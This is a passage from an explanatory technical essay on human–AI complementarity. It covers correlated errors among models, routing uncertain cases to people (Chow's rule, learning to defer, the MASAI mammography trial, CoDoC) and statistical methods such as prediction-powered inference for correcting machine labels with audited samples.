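Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, turn this into a formula. Each judge has a noisy signal about the right answer, with a strength *d*, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' signals. The strength of the combined signal is

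√((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)).

For two equally good judges, this becomes *d* × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). It equals *d* when ρ is 1, so a perfectly correlated second judge adds nothing.

To estimate the correlations, the researchers had 145 people classify distorted photographs and ran five image classifiers on the same pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Adding a second, equally good judge makes the signal 8% stronger at a correlation of 0.7 and 20% stronger at 0.4. A machine that is somewhat worse than a person can therefore be a better partner for that person than another person would be, and adding a person can still improve the accuracy of machines that outperform them.

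With correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, the weaker partner's signal must be nearly 80% as strong as the other's to help more than a second judge of the stronger kind would. AlexNet, the weakest of the five classifiers in the experiment, did not always meet this standard. Nobody can tell from a single case whether the combination is helping. That comparison requires ground truth, so it can only be made afterwards, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

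### Language models as extra judges

Language models make it cheap to add votes. *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024) treats each model as another worker and combines its labels with the crowd's using existing aggregation methods. This requires no software changes, but it makes the assumption that workers err independently harder to defend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing the best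 model from each company is therefore not a reliable way to get independent votes.

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best model 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

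An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how far correlation alone accounts for this. A majority's accuracy is approximately Φ((*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, *p* is the voters' average accuracy and *n* is the number of effective votes. The panel's average accuracy of 67.5% and 2.18 effective votes give about 71%. The close match may be partly luck, because the formula is for questions with two possible answers and Kohli's had three.

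Aggregating the votes with Dawid-Skene or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights came from the correct answers. On two further sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That comparison somewhat favours the single model, because Kohli could identify the best one only after scoring them all. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the shared errors may be minority readings.

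Models also share errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these studies, but Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, so there is little reason to expect that progress alone will make models' errors independent.

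Using a second model to check a first model's answers helps less than you would expect from the checker's accuracy, because the two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Machine labels can still help estimate a total, such as the number of errors in a week, if people check a random sample of the labels. But for deciding a single case, one vote from a person who works independently may be more useful than several votes from models.

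### Crowd workers who use language models

Crowd workers' votes are independent only if the workers produce their own answers. Suppose that 40% of workers submit the same language model's answer instead. In 35% of three-person votes, at least two workers would submit the model's answer, so it would win. If the model and the workers are each right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to about 86%. Dawid-Skene may not detect this copying, because workers who copy from the same source agree with each other and so appear reliable.

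The share of workers who do this is uncertain. The estimate of up to 46% dates from 2023 and concerned Mechanical Turk, which has closed. A newer figure is a share of researchers, not workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who work on language technology and related subjects, and 44% reported seeing signs of language models in their crowdsourced data. Nearly all of those had expected it, but half did not know what precautions to take.

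The researchers mostly looked for a distinctive writing style and unusually fast answers. Both signs are unreliable, since a worker can edit the text or wait before submitting it, and some people write quickly or in a formal style. The survey concerned free-text answers. A worker who asks a model whether to click "yes" or "no" leaves no writing style to examine, so copying is probably harder to detect in the votes that aggregation relies on.

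## Choosing which cases a person sees

One independent human judgement can be worth more than several machine votes, but the company with 10,000 answers a week would need 500 hours to get one for every answer. Reviewers would spend most of that time on correct answers. If the company can tell which answers are likely to contain errors, its reviewers can read only those. Researchers call this selective prediction. The machine handles the cases it will probably get right and sends the others to a person. The share of cases it handles is called its coverage.

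### Chow's rule

The classic rule, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is that the machine should pass a case to a person when its chance of error exceeds the cost of review, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with a review cost of 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and sends everything in between to a person. It gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, so the estimates need to be accurate only near the two thresholds.

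The company can apply the rule using dollar amounts. Suppose three minutes of a reviewer's time cost $1.50 and a serious error costs $60. If reviewers caught every error, it would pay to read any answer with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Because they catch only 80%, the threshold rises to about 3.1%, ignoring the cost of replacing correct answers that they reject. If the company can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, it has to treat each as having a 5% chance of error, which is above the threshold, so it should read them all.

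Now suppose the machine gives each answer a risk score, and the 1,000 answers with the highest scores contain 300 of the 500 errors:

| | Riskiest 1,000 | Other 9,000 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of error | 30% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Hours to read them | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Errors reviewers would catch | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Errors caught per hour | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

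Under Chow's rule, the company now reads only the 1,000 riskiest answers. That takes a tenth of the time, but 260 errors reach customers, compared with 100 under full review. Of these 260, 200 are in unread answers and 60 are missed by reviewers. Reading the other 9,000 answers would cost $13,500 and prevent $9,600 of harm, so the company is still better off leaving them unread. If a serious error cost more than about $84, full review would be worth the money.

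### Error against coverage

A company often can't put a price on an error. It can still plot the error rate among the answers that nobody reads against the machine's coverage. If the next-riskiest 1,000 answers contain another 80 errors, and the 3,000 after that another 70, the curve runs through these points:

| Answers read | Coverage | Errors left among unread answers | Error rate among unread answers |
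|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 120 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50 | 1.0% |

Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong, and a risk score determines which cases go to a person. If the score is useless, the error rate on the cases left to the model stays at 5% however many are sent for review. A perfect score would bring that rate down to zero at 95% coverage, where the model handles 95% of cases and a person sees the 5% it would get wrong.

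The company can choose a point on the curve by setting a cost for each review (as Chow did), a maximum error rate for unread answers, or the number of answers to read. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three and only the risk threshold differs. The company sends a reviewer every case whose risk is above the threshold, choosing at random among cases exactly at it if necessary.

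Fixing the number of cases reviewed suits an organisation limited by how fast its reviewers can work, a situation that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also addresses. With 100 hours of review capacity, the company reads the riskiest 2,000 answers and catches 304 errors, compared with 80 if it picked 2,000 at random. A threshold fixed in advance controls only the average number of cases sent to review, so a busy week can still leave a queue.

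The choice also determines how accurate the risk score must be. If the company reads a fixed number of answers, the score only has to rank them correctly by risk, and consistently overconfident scores may still do that. If the company uses a threshold in money or a maximum error rate, the probabilities themselves have to be accurate.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case sent for review, as if people were equally good at all of them. But some cases that are hard for the machine are even harder for a person.

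Suppose the company receives 100 questions about old contracts, whose terms are scattered across hundreds of documents. The machine gets 60% of these right, and a member of staff who answers instead gets 50%. Another 100 questions come from customers who are being sarcastic. Here the machine gets 85% right and staff get 97%. If the machine's confidence is calibrated, the possible rules compare as follows:

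| Rule | Old contracts right | Sarcastic questions right | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine answers everything | 60 | 85 | 145 |
| Staff answer when the machine's confidence is below 80% | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| Staff answer when they are more likely to be right | 60 | 97 | 157 |

The rule based only on the machine's confidence does worse than using no people, because it gives staff the questions they are bad at instead of the ones they are good at.

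Methods for learning to defer aim for the last rule in the table. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed an early one in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the objective as the average number of mistakes made by whoever ends up answering:

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

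Here *h*(*x*) is the machine's answer to case *x*, *m* is the person's answer and *y* is the right one. The system passes the case on if *r*(*x*) is 1 and keeps it if *r*(*x*) is 0. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E stands for the average over all cases. The objective is lowest if the system passes on a case whenever

highest probability of any answer, given *x* ≤ P(*m* = *y*, given *x*).

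The right-hand side is the person's chance of being right on a case like this one. The person may have information that the machine lacks, for instance because they can phone the customer. The system can estimate this chance without that information, but it needs a record of the person's past answers to learn where they tend to be right.

Training a model directly on this objective is hard. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss, but most small adjustments don't change the number of mistakes, so the count can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the count would, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model.

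Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "pass it on" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total weight of 1 between the ordinary answers and this extra one, and its loss on each training case is

−log *p*(*y*) − 1(*m* = *y*) × log *p*(pass it on),

where *p* is the weight on each option. The first part rewards weight on the right answer. The second part applies only to cases that the person got right, and rewards weight on passing the case on. If an answer has probability η and the person is right with probability *q*, the loss is lowest when that answer gets a weight of η/(1 + *q*) and "pass it on" gets *q*/(1 + *q*). For the old contracts, if the machine's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, these weights are 0.40 and 0.33, so the machine keeps the question. For a sarcastic question they are 0.43 and 0.49, so a person gets it.

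A simpler method is to train the model first, estimate the person's accuracy separately and then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to fit every case. In their example, the person is always right on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained without regard to the person is fitted to both groups and may do badly on each. If the model and the rule for assigning cases are trained together, the larger group can be left to the person and the model can be fitted to the smaller one.

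That solution sends at least half of the cases to a person, which may be far more than the staff can handle. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a penalty for consulting a person that can include a fixed amount, β, for each consultation. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1, the system should pass a case on only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than β. The company could raise β until the staff can handle the number of cases they receive. The sarcastic questions would still go to staff at a β of 0.10 but not at 0.15, because staff are 12 percentage points more likely than the machine to be right about them.

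### Tests with people

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method with simulated experts and with experts based on recorded human labels. People who know a machine has selected their cases may behave differently. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues had people judge wildlife conservation cases that a machine had deferred to them. The participants were more accurate when they knew the machine had deferred but didn't see its answer. A deferral system can easily work this way, as reCAPTCHA did.

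How much people gain also depends on how well the machine's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was the most common. After giving a first answer, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. On their own they were right about 55% of the time. The researchers measured the quality of the AI's confidence by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

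| AI's accuracy | Chance that the right answer has higher confidence | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% (no better than chance) | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

In one experiment, an AI with 55% accuracy was more useful than most of those with 66%, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. The most accurate AI may therefore be the wrong choice for a system that passes some cases to people. The experiment did not test routing itself, because participants saw every case and decided for themselves whether to rely on the AI. They also learned the right answer after each trial, which reviewers seldom do.

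### Breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening provides much better evidence about routing in practice. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce and very few of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a risk score could identify which mammograms need a second reader.

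Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. The score determined what happened next:

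- Scores 1 to 9: one radiologist read the examination.
- Score 10: two radiologists read it.
- The top 1%: two radiologists read it, with instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to read the images first and switch on the marks at the end, but they could see the risk score from the start.

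The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report that result. The two papers together give these figures:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
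|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

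About 90% of the AI-supported examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The average number of readings per woman fell by 44%, from 2.07 to 1.15.

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 1.2 times as high, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this outcome, but does not show that it was better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

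Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Radiologists may have found them earlier, when treatment is easier, but some may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase, which counts somewhat against overdiagnosis. However, Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were outcomes of the trial.

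In the MASAI trial, radiologists in the AI-supported group got risk scores, marks on the images and an instruction about the highest-risk 1% of examinations, and fewer of their examinations had a second reading. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, and the higher detection rate may be due more to the marks and scores than to the routing. The result supports removing the second reader from low-risk cases, but every examination still had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test removing the only one.

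Other trials divided the work differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every examination, and the cancer detection rate was 4% higher than with standard reading. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of these studies and MASAI but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

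### CoDoC

MASAI's researchers used the machine's score alone to decide which cases went to a second reader. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google, also uses data on how well clinicians judge cases with each score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023).

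CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has an existing diagnostic program's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It doesn't use the images. From these cases it estimates the range of scores in which the clinicians are more reliable than the program. If a new case's score falls within that range, CoDoC passes the case to clinicians. Otherwise it uses the program's answer. A hospital can therefore add CoDoC to a program it has bought without having to retrain that program.

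On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing no more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial programs tested. These savings are larger than MASAI's partly because CoDoC lets the machine decide some cases without a clinician reading them. They are also less certain, because the researchers calculated them from readings that clinicians had already made in their normal work, without using the system.

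### Language-model judges that escalate

A language model can do the first check on text in much the same way. A language-model judge is a model that grades the output of other models, for example by choosing which of two answers people would prefer. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi describe a judge that can decline to decide:

1. The judge imitates several human raters, each represented by a few examples of judgements. Its confidence depends on how far the imitations agree.
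2. The researchers use comparisons that people have already judged to find a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people often enough, say 80% of the time.
3. A cheap model judges each new comparison first. If its confidence is below the threshold, a stronger model tries.
4. If no model is confident enough, the comparison remains undecided, and a person can take it.

The method reached 80% agreement with people on a set of chatbot comparisons and settled almost 80% of the cases. GPT-4 alone almost never reached that level of agreement on the same set. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the method would work with any model that gives a usable confidence score. The method's guarantee applies to the settled cases as a whole, not to each one, and holds only while new cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

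If a judge settled 80% of the company's answers, people would need 100 hours to read the remaining 2,000. But the judge may share blind spots with the model that wrote the answers, as the models in Kohli's panel did with each other, and people would not see the errors it missed.

### Where routing fails

Routing can't catch an error that the machine makes with high confidence. The company's 200 errors with low risk scores go out unread. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that an AI system had correctly marked only 16 of 46 interval cancers on the earlier screening images and had marked the wrong place in another 11. A human reader would not have caught all the rest, because radiologists who re-examined the images found no sign of cancer in 19 of the 46.

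*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the machine's probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. Suppose the company's machine reports a 2% risk of error on refund questions when the true figure is 10%. With a general threshold of 3.1%, all of these answers go out unread. A threshold below 2% for refunds would send them to a reviewer, but the company first has to discover that the reported risk is wrong. Its reviewers can't help because they never see these answers. Random checks of unread answers could reveal the error.

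Changes in the data cause a similar problem. Suppose the company changes its returns policy and the machine confidently keeps quoting the old one, adding 300 errors to the unread answers. Reviewers still read 1,000 answers a week and catch 240 errors, so their figures look normal while the errors reaching customers rise from 260 to 560. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use in hospitals that scored only 0.63 in an independent test on outside data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With learning to defer, the estimate of the person's accuracy can also go out of date, for example when experienced staff leave.

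Finally, routing changes the reviewers' work. The company's figure of 240 caught errors assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors and need three minutes per answer, as they did when they read everything. The riskiest answers are likely to be harder. If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors and need six minutes per answer, they catch 180 errors in 100 hours, or 1.8 an hour instead of 4.8. That is still more than twice the rate under full review, but it takes twice the planned time. CoDoC's estimates face the same uncertainty, since the clinicians made their readings amid a normal mix of cases. On the other hand, errors are six times as common among the riskiest answers as among all answers, which may help reviewers stay alert. The company can measure reviewers' speed and catch rate by timing them on the selected answers and planting known errors among them.

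## Checking a sample to correct machine results

An audit sample can reveal errors that routing doesn't send to reviewers because the machine gave those answers high confidence scores. The company draws the sample at random from everything the machine has produced, and people check each case carefully. Every answer has the same chance of selection, whatever its risk score, so errors should be about as common in the sample as in the full output.

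Suppose the company draws 400 of the week's 10,000 answers, and its auditors check them so carefully that they find every error. They find 20, which gives an estimated error rate of 5%. Another random 400 would probably contain a few more or a few less. The usual 95% margin for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

or 2.1 percentage points here. The true rate is therefore probably between 2.9% and 7.1%, which means between 290 and 710 errors that week. The total number of answers hardly matters, and 400 answers drawn from a million would give almost the same margin. To halve the margin, though, the auditors would have to check 1,600.

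The audit lets the company estimate how many answers are wrong, but it can correct only the 20 errors it found. About 480 errors remain among the 9,600 unaudited answers, and the audit doesn't show which ones they are. Reviewing the riskiest 2,000 answers catches 304 errors but doesn't show how many are left in the rest, so neither check can replace the other.

### Prediction-powered inference

Careful checking is expensive, while an automatic checker can look at every answer but makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. They take the machine's average over all cases and add the average difference between the human and machine verdicts in the sample:

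estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *f*(*xⱼ*)).

Here *f* is 1 if the checker flags an answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *y* is 1 if the auditors find an error. The first sum runs over all *N* answers and the second over the *n* audited ones. The variance of the estimate is

Var(*y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without any assumption about how the machine works.

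Suppose the company's checker flags 5.5% of all 10,000 answers. In the audit sample, its verdicts compare with the auditors' like this:

| | Auditors find an error | Auditors find the answer sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Checker doesn't flag it | 2 | 376 | 378 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The difference *y* − *f* is 1 for the two missed errors, −1 for the four false flags and 0 for the other 394 answers. Its average is −2/400, or −0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.5% − 0.5% = 5%. The margin is

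1.96 × √(0.015/400 + 0.052/10,000),

which is about 1.3 points instead of 2.1. An audit without the checker would need about 1,100 answers to be this precise.

The margin narrows because the checker shows whether the sample is typical. If the sample had contained 28 errors by bad luck, the checker would probably have flagged more than 5.5% of it, the share it flags overall. Subtracting its flags would then remove most of the excess. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from cases where the checker and the auditors disagree.

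### Why a poor checker brings little gain

With a poor checker, there are more disagreements. The method can then do worse than the auditors' verdicts alone, as Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out. They fix this by giving the checker a weight λ:

estimate = auditors' error rate in the sample + λ × (checker's flag rate overall − its flag rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the checker. For any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased, and a suitable weight guarantees a variance no higher than that of human labels alone, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). For the company's audit, three checkers would give these margins:

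| Checker | Flags in the sample | Errors among them | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 | 18 | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Mediocre | 20 | 10 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Flags answers at random | 20 | 1 | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |

The mediocre checker finds half of the errors, and half of the answers it flags contain errors. It might be useful for choosing which answers to review, but it hardly improves the audit.

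### Auditing uncertain cases more often

The company can also improve the sample by checking a larger share of the high-risk answers. In the earlier example, the 1,000 answers with the highest risk scores contained 300 errors and the other 9,000 contained 200. If the auditors checked 100 answers from the first group and 300 from the second, they would find about 30 errors in the first and 6 or 7 in the second. Dividing the total number of errors found by 400 would give an error rate of about 9%, which is too high because they oversampled the group where errors were common.

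Weighting each audited answer by the number of answers it represents corrects this. Each audited answer represents 10 answers in the risky group and 30 in the other group. The weighted total is about 300 + 200 = 500 errors, which is correct, and the margin of error is about 1.7 points instead of 2.1. An audit of only the riskiest 400 answers could not produce this estimate, because it would include none of the other 9,600.

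Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the general version. If π(*x*) is the probability of auditing case *x*, and ξ is 1 if the case is audited and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*) + (*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*)) × ξᵢ/π(*xᵢ*)].

They show that the variance is lowest when π(*x*) is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error on cases like *x*. Nobody knows that size in advance, so they estimate it from the machine's uncertainty or from its past errors.

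Their tests used data whose true answers were already known and counted how many labels each method needed to reach the same margin of error. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 US election, sampling the uncertain cases needed over 85% fewer labels than plain random sampling. It needed about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling, so most of the saving came from using predictions at all. For the link between age and income in census data, it needed about 80% fewer labels than plain random sampling and over 60% fewer than prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling.

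Inaccurate estimates of the machine's uncertainty can undo these gains. Suppose the company gives each of the machine's most confident answers a one-in-1,000 chance of being audited. A single error found among them would count as 1,000 errors and add ten percentage points to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. If the company gives the two equal weight and audits 4% of answers overall, every answer has at least a 2% chance of being audited, so no audited answer counts as more than 50.

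Mixing uncertainty-based sampling with random sampling doesn't always help enough. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten examples, choosing cases by the model's uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random, until they began retraining the model on new answers as they arrived. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a case in which uncertainty-based sampling gave a much more variable estimate than uniform sampling. A company with an untested risk score is safer starting with a plain random audit.

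### Correcting the scores of language-model judges

Developers often report the share of a system's answers that a language-model judge marks as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this raw score misleads. For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a system is right 50% of the time, the judge will accept 45% + 15% = 60% of its answers. If a system is right 95% of the time, the judge will accept 87%. The raw score overstates the weaker system's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 45 percentage points to 27.

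People can measure the judge's two rates by grading a sample of the same answers. If *q₁* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *q₀* the share of incorrect ones that it rejects, the corrected score is

(raw score + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1).

For the strong system this gives (0.87 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.95. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any error in the inputs, and the divisor would be close to zero for a judge that was close to guessing. For the judge above and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human-graded answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. People can reduce the number they need to grade by starting with a few answers of each kind and then concentrating on the kind that adds more uncertainty.

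For the company's audit, this correction also gives 5%, with a slightly wider margin of 1.4 points. Its advantage is that it works even when the human-graded answers contain a different share of errors from the answers under test. The company could reuse grades from an earlier month, when errors were more common, as long as the judge's two rates had not changed. Reusing those grades can bias prediction-powered inference.

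But the rates may well differ between systems. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes judges that give answers higher scores because of their position, length or model family, and proposes correcting the judge's confidence separately within each such group. If a judge gives higher scores to its own family's style, rates measured on one company's answers don't apply to another's, and people have to grade a sample from each.

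### When machine labels distort a comparison

Companies and researchers often compare groups, and even a very accurate checker can mislead them. Suppose a company's machine answers 2,000 refund questions and 8,000 other questions, and 5% of its answers in each group are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the errors in each group, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the correct refund answers and 1% of the other correct answers. The checker is right 98% of the time overall, but it flags 9.3% of the refund answers and 5.5% of the rest. The company might conclude that its machine is much worse at refund questions, although the error rates are the same.

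In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of problem and found that with labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. More machine labels would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value before the comparison:

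1. Experts label a random sample, in which each document has a known chance π of selection.
2. A program learns from these labels to predict the expert's verdict, using the machine's label and other facts about the document. It makes each prediction *g* without using that document's own expert label.
3. Each document gets the value *g* + (*R*/π) × (*y* − *g*), where *R* is 1 if an expert labelled it and 0 if not.
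4. The researcher runs the comparison on these values.

If an answer has a 4% chance of selection and a prediction of 0.1, its value is 0.1 if it is not audited, 0.1 + 25 × 0.9 = 22.6 if it is audited and wrong, and −2.4 if it is audited and sound. These values are meaningless for single answers, but their average is right for each group, however bad the predictions are. This holds only if every document has a known chance of selection above zero, and that chance is unknown when auditors pick whatever looks interesting.

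Egami and colleagues also tested the method on estimates of how common a category is, with 100 expert labels per task. The machine labels came from flan-ul2, a language model that is now long out of date:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias without correction | Intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | Intervals containing the truth, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% |
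| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The expert labels alone also gave nearly correct intervals. Adding the corrected machine labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points for misinformation, but only from 5.0 to 4.9 for toxicity, where the model did little better than chance.

### How often uncorrected labels change a conclusion

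In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often replacing human labels with machine labels changes the conclusions of social science research. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and compared the conclusions.

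Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed the difference in 32% of the cases where the human labels showed one, and reversed it in 4%. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

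Much stronger models have appeared since the study, and they may well make fewer mistakes, as the larger models in the study did, although the gains were already shrinking with size. The choice of model and prompt wording can also be abused. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one.

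Baumann and colleagues then compared ways of using a few human labels. Using 100 human labels alone reduced false findings to around 10%, while mixing human and machine labels without correction left them at 30% or more. Correction methods, including Egami's, also reduced false findings, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture's. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone was best on average but still led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

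The guarantee that a well-weighted combination is no worse than human labels alone concerns the width of margins of error in large samples. Baumann and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts based on 1,000 human labels or fewer, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with it. Their results suggest that researchers who can afford 1,000 expert labels should first analyze those labels alone.

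### Auditors make mistakes too

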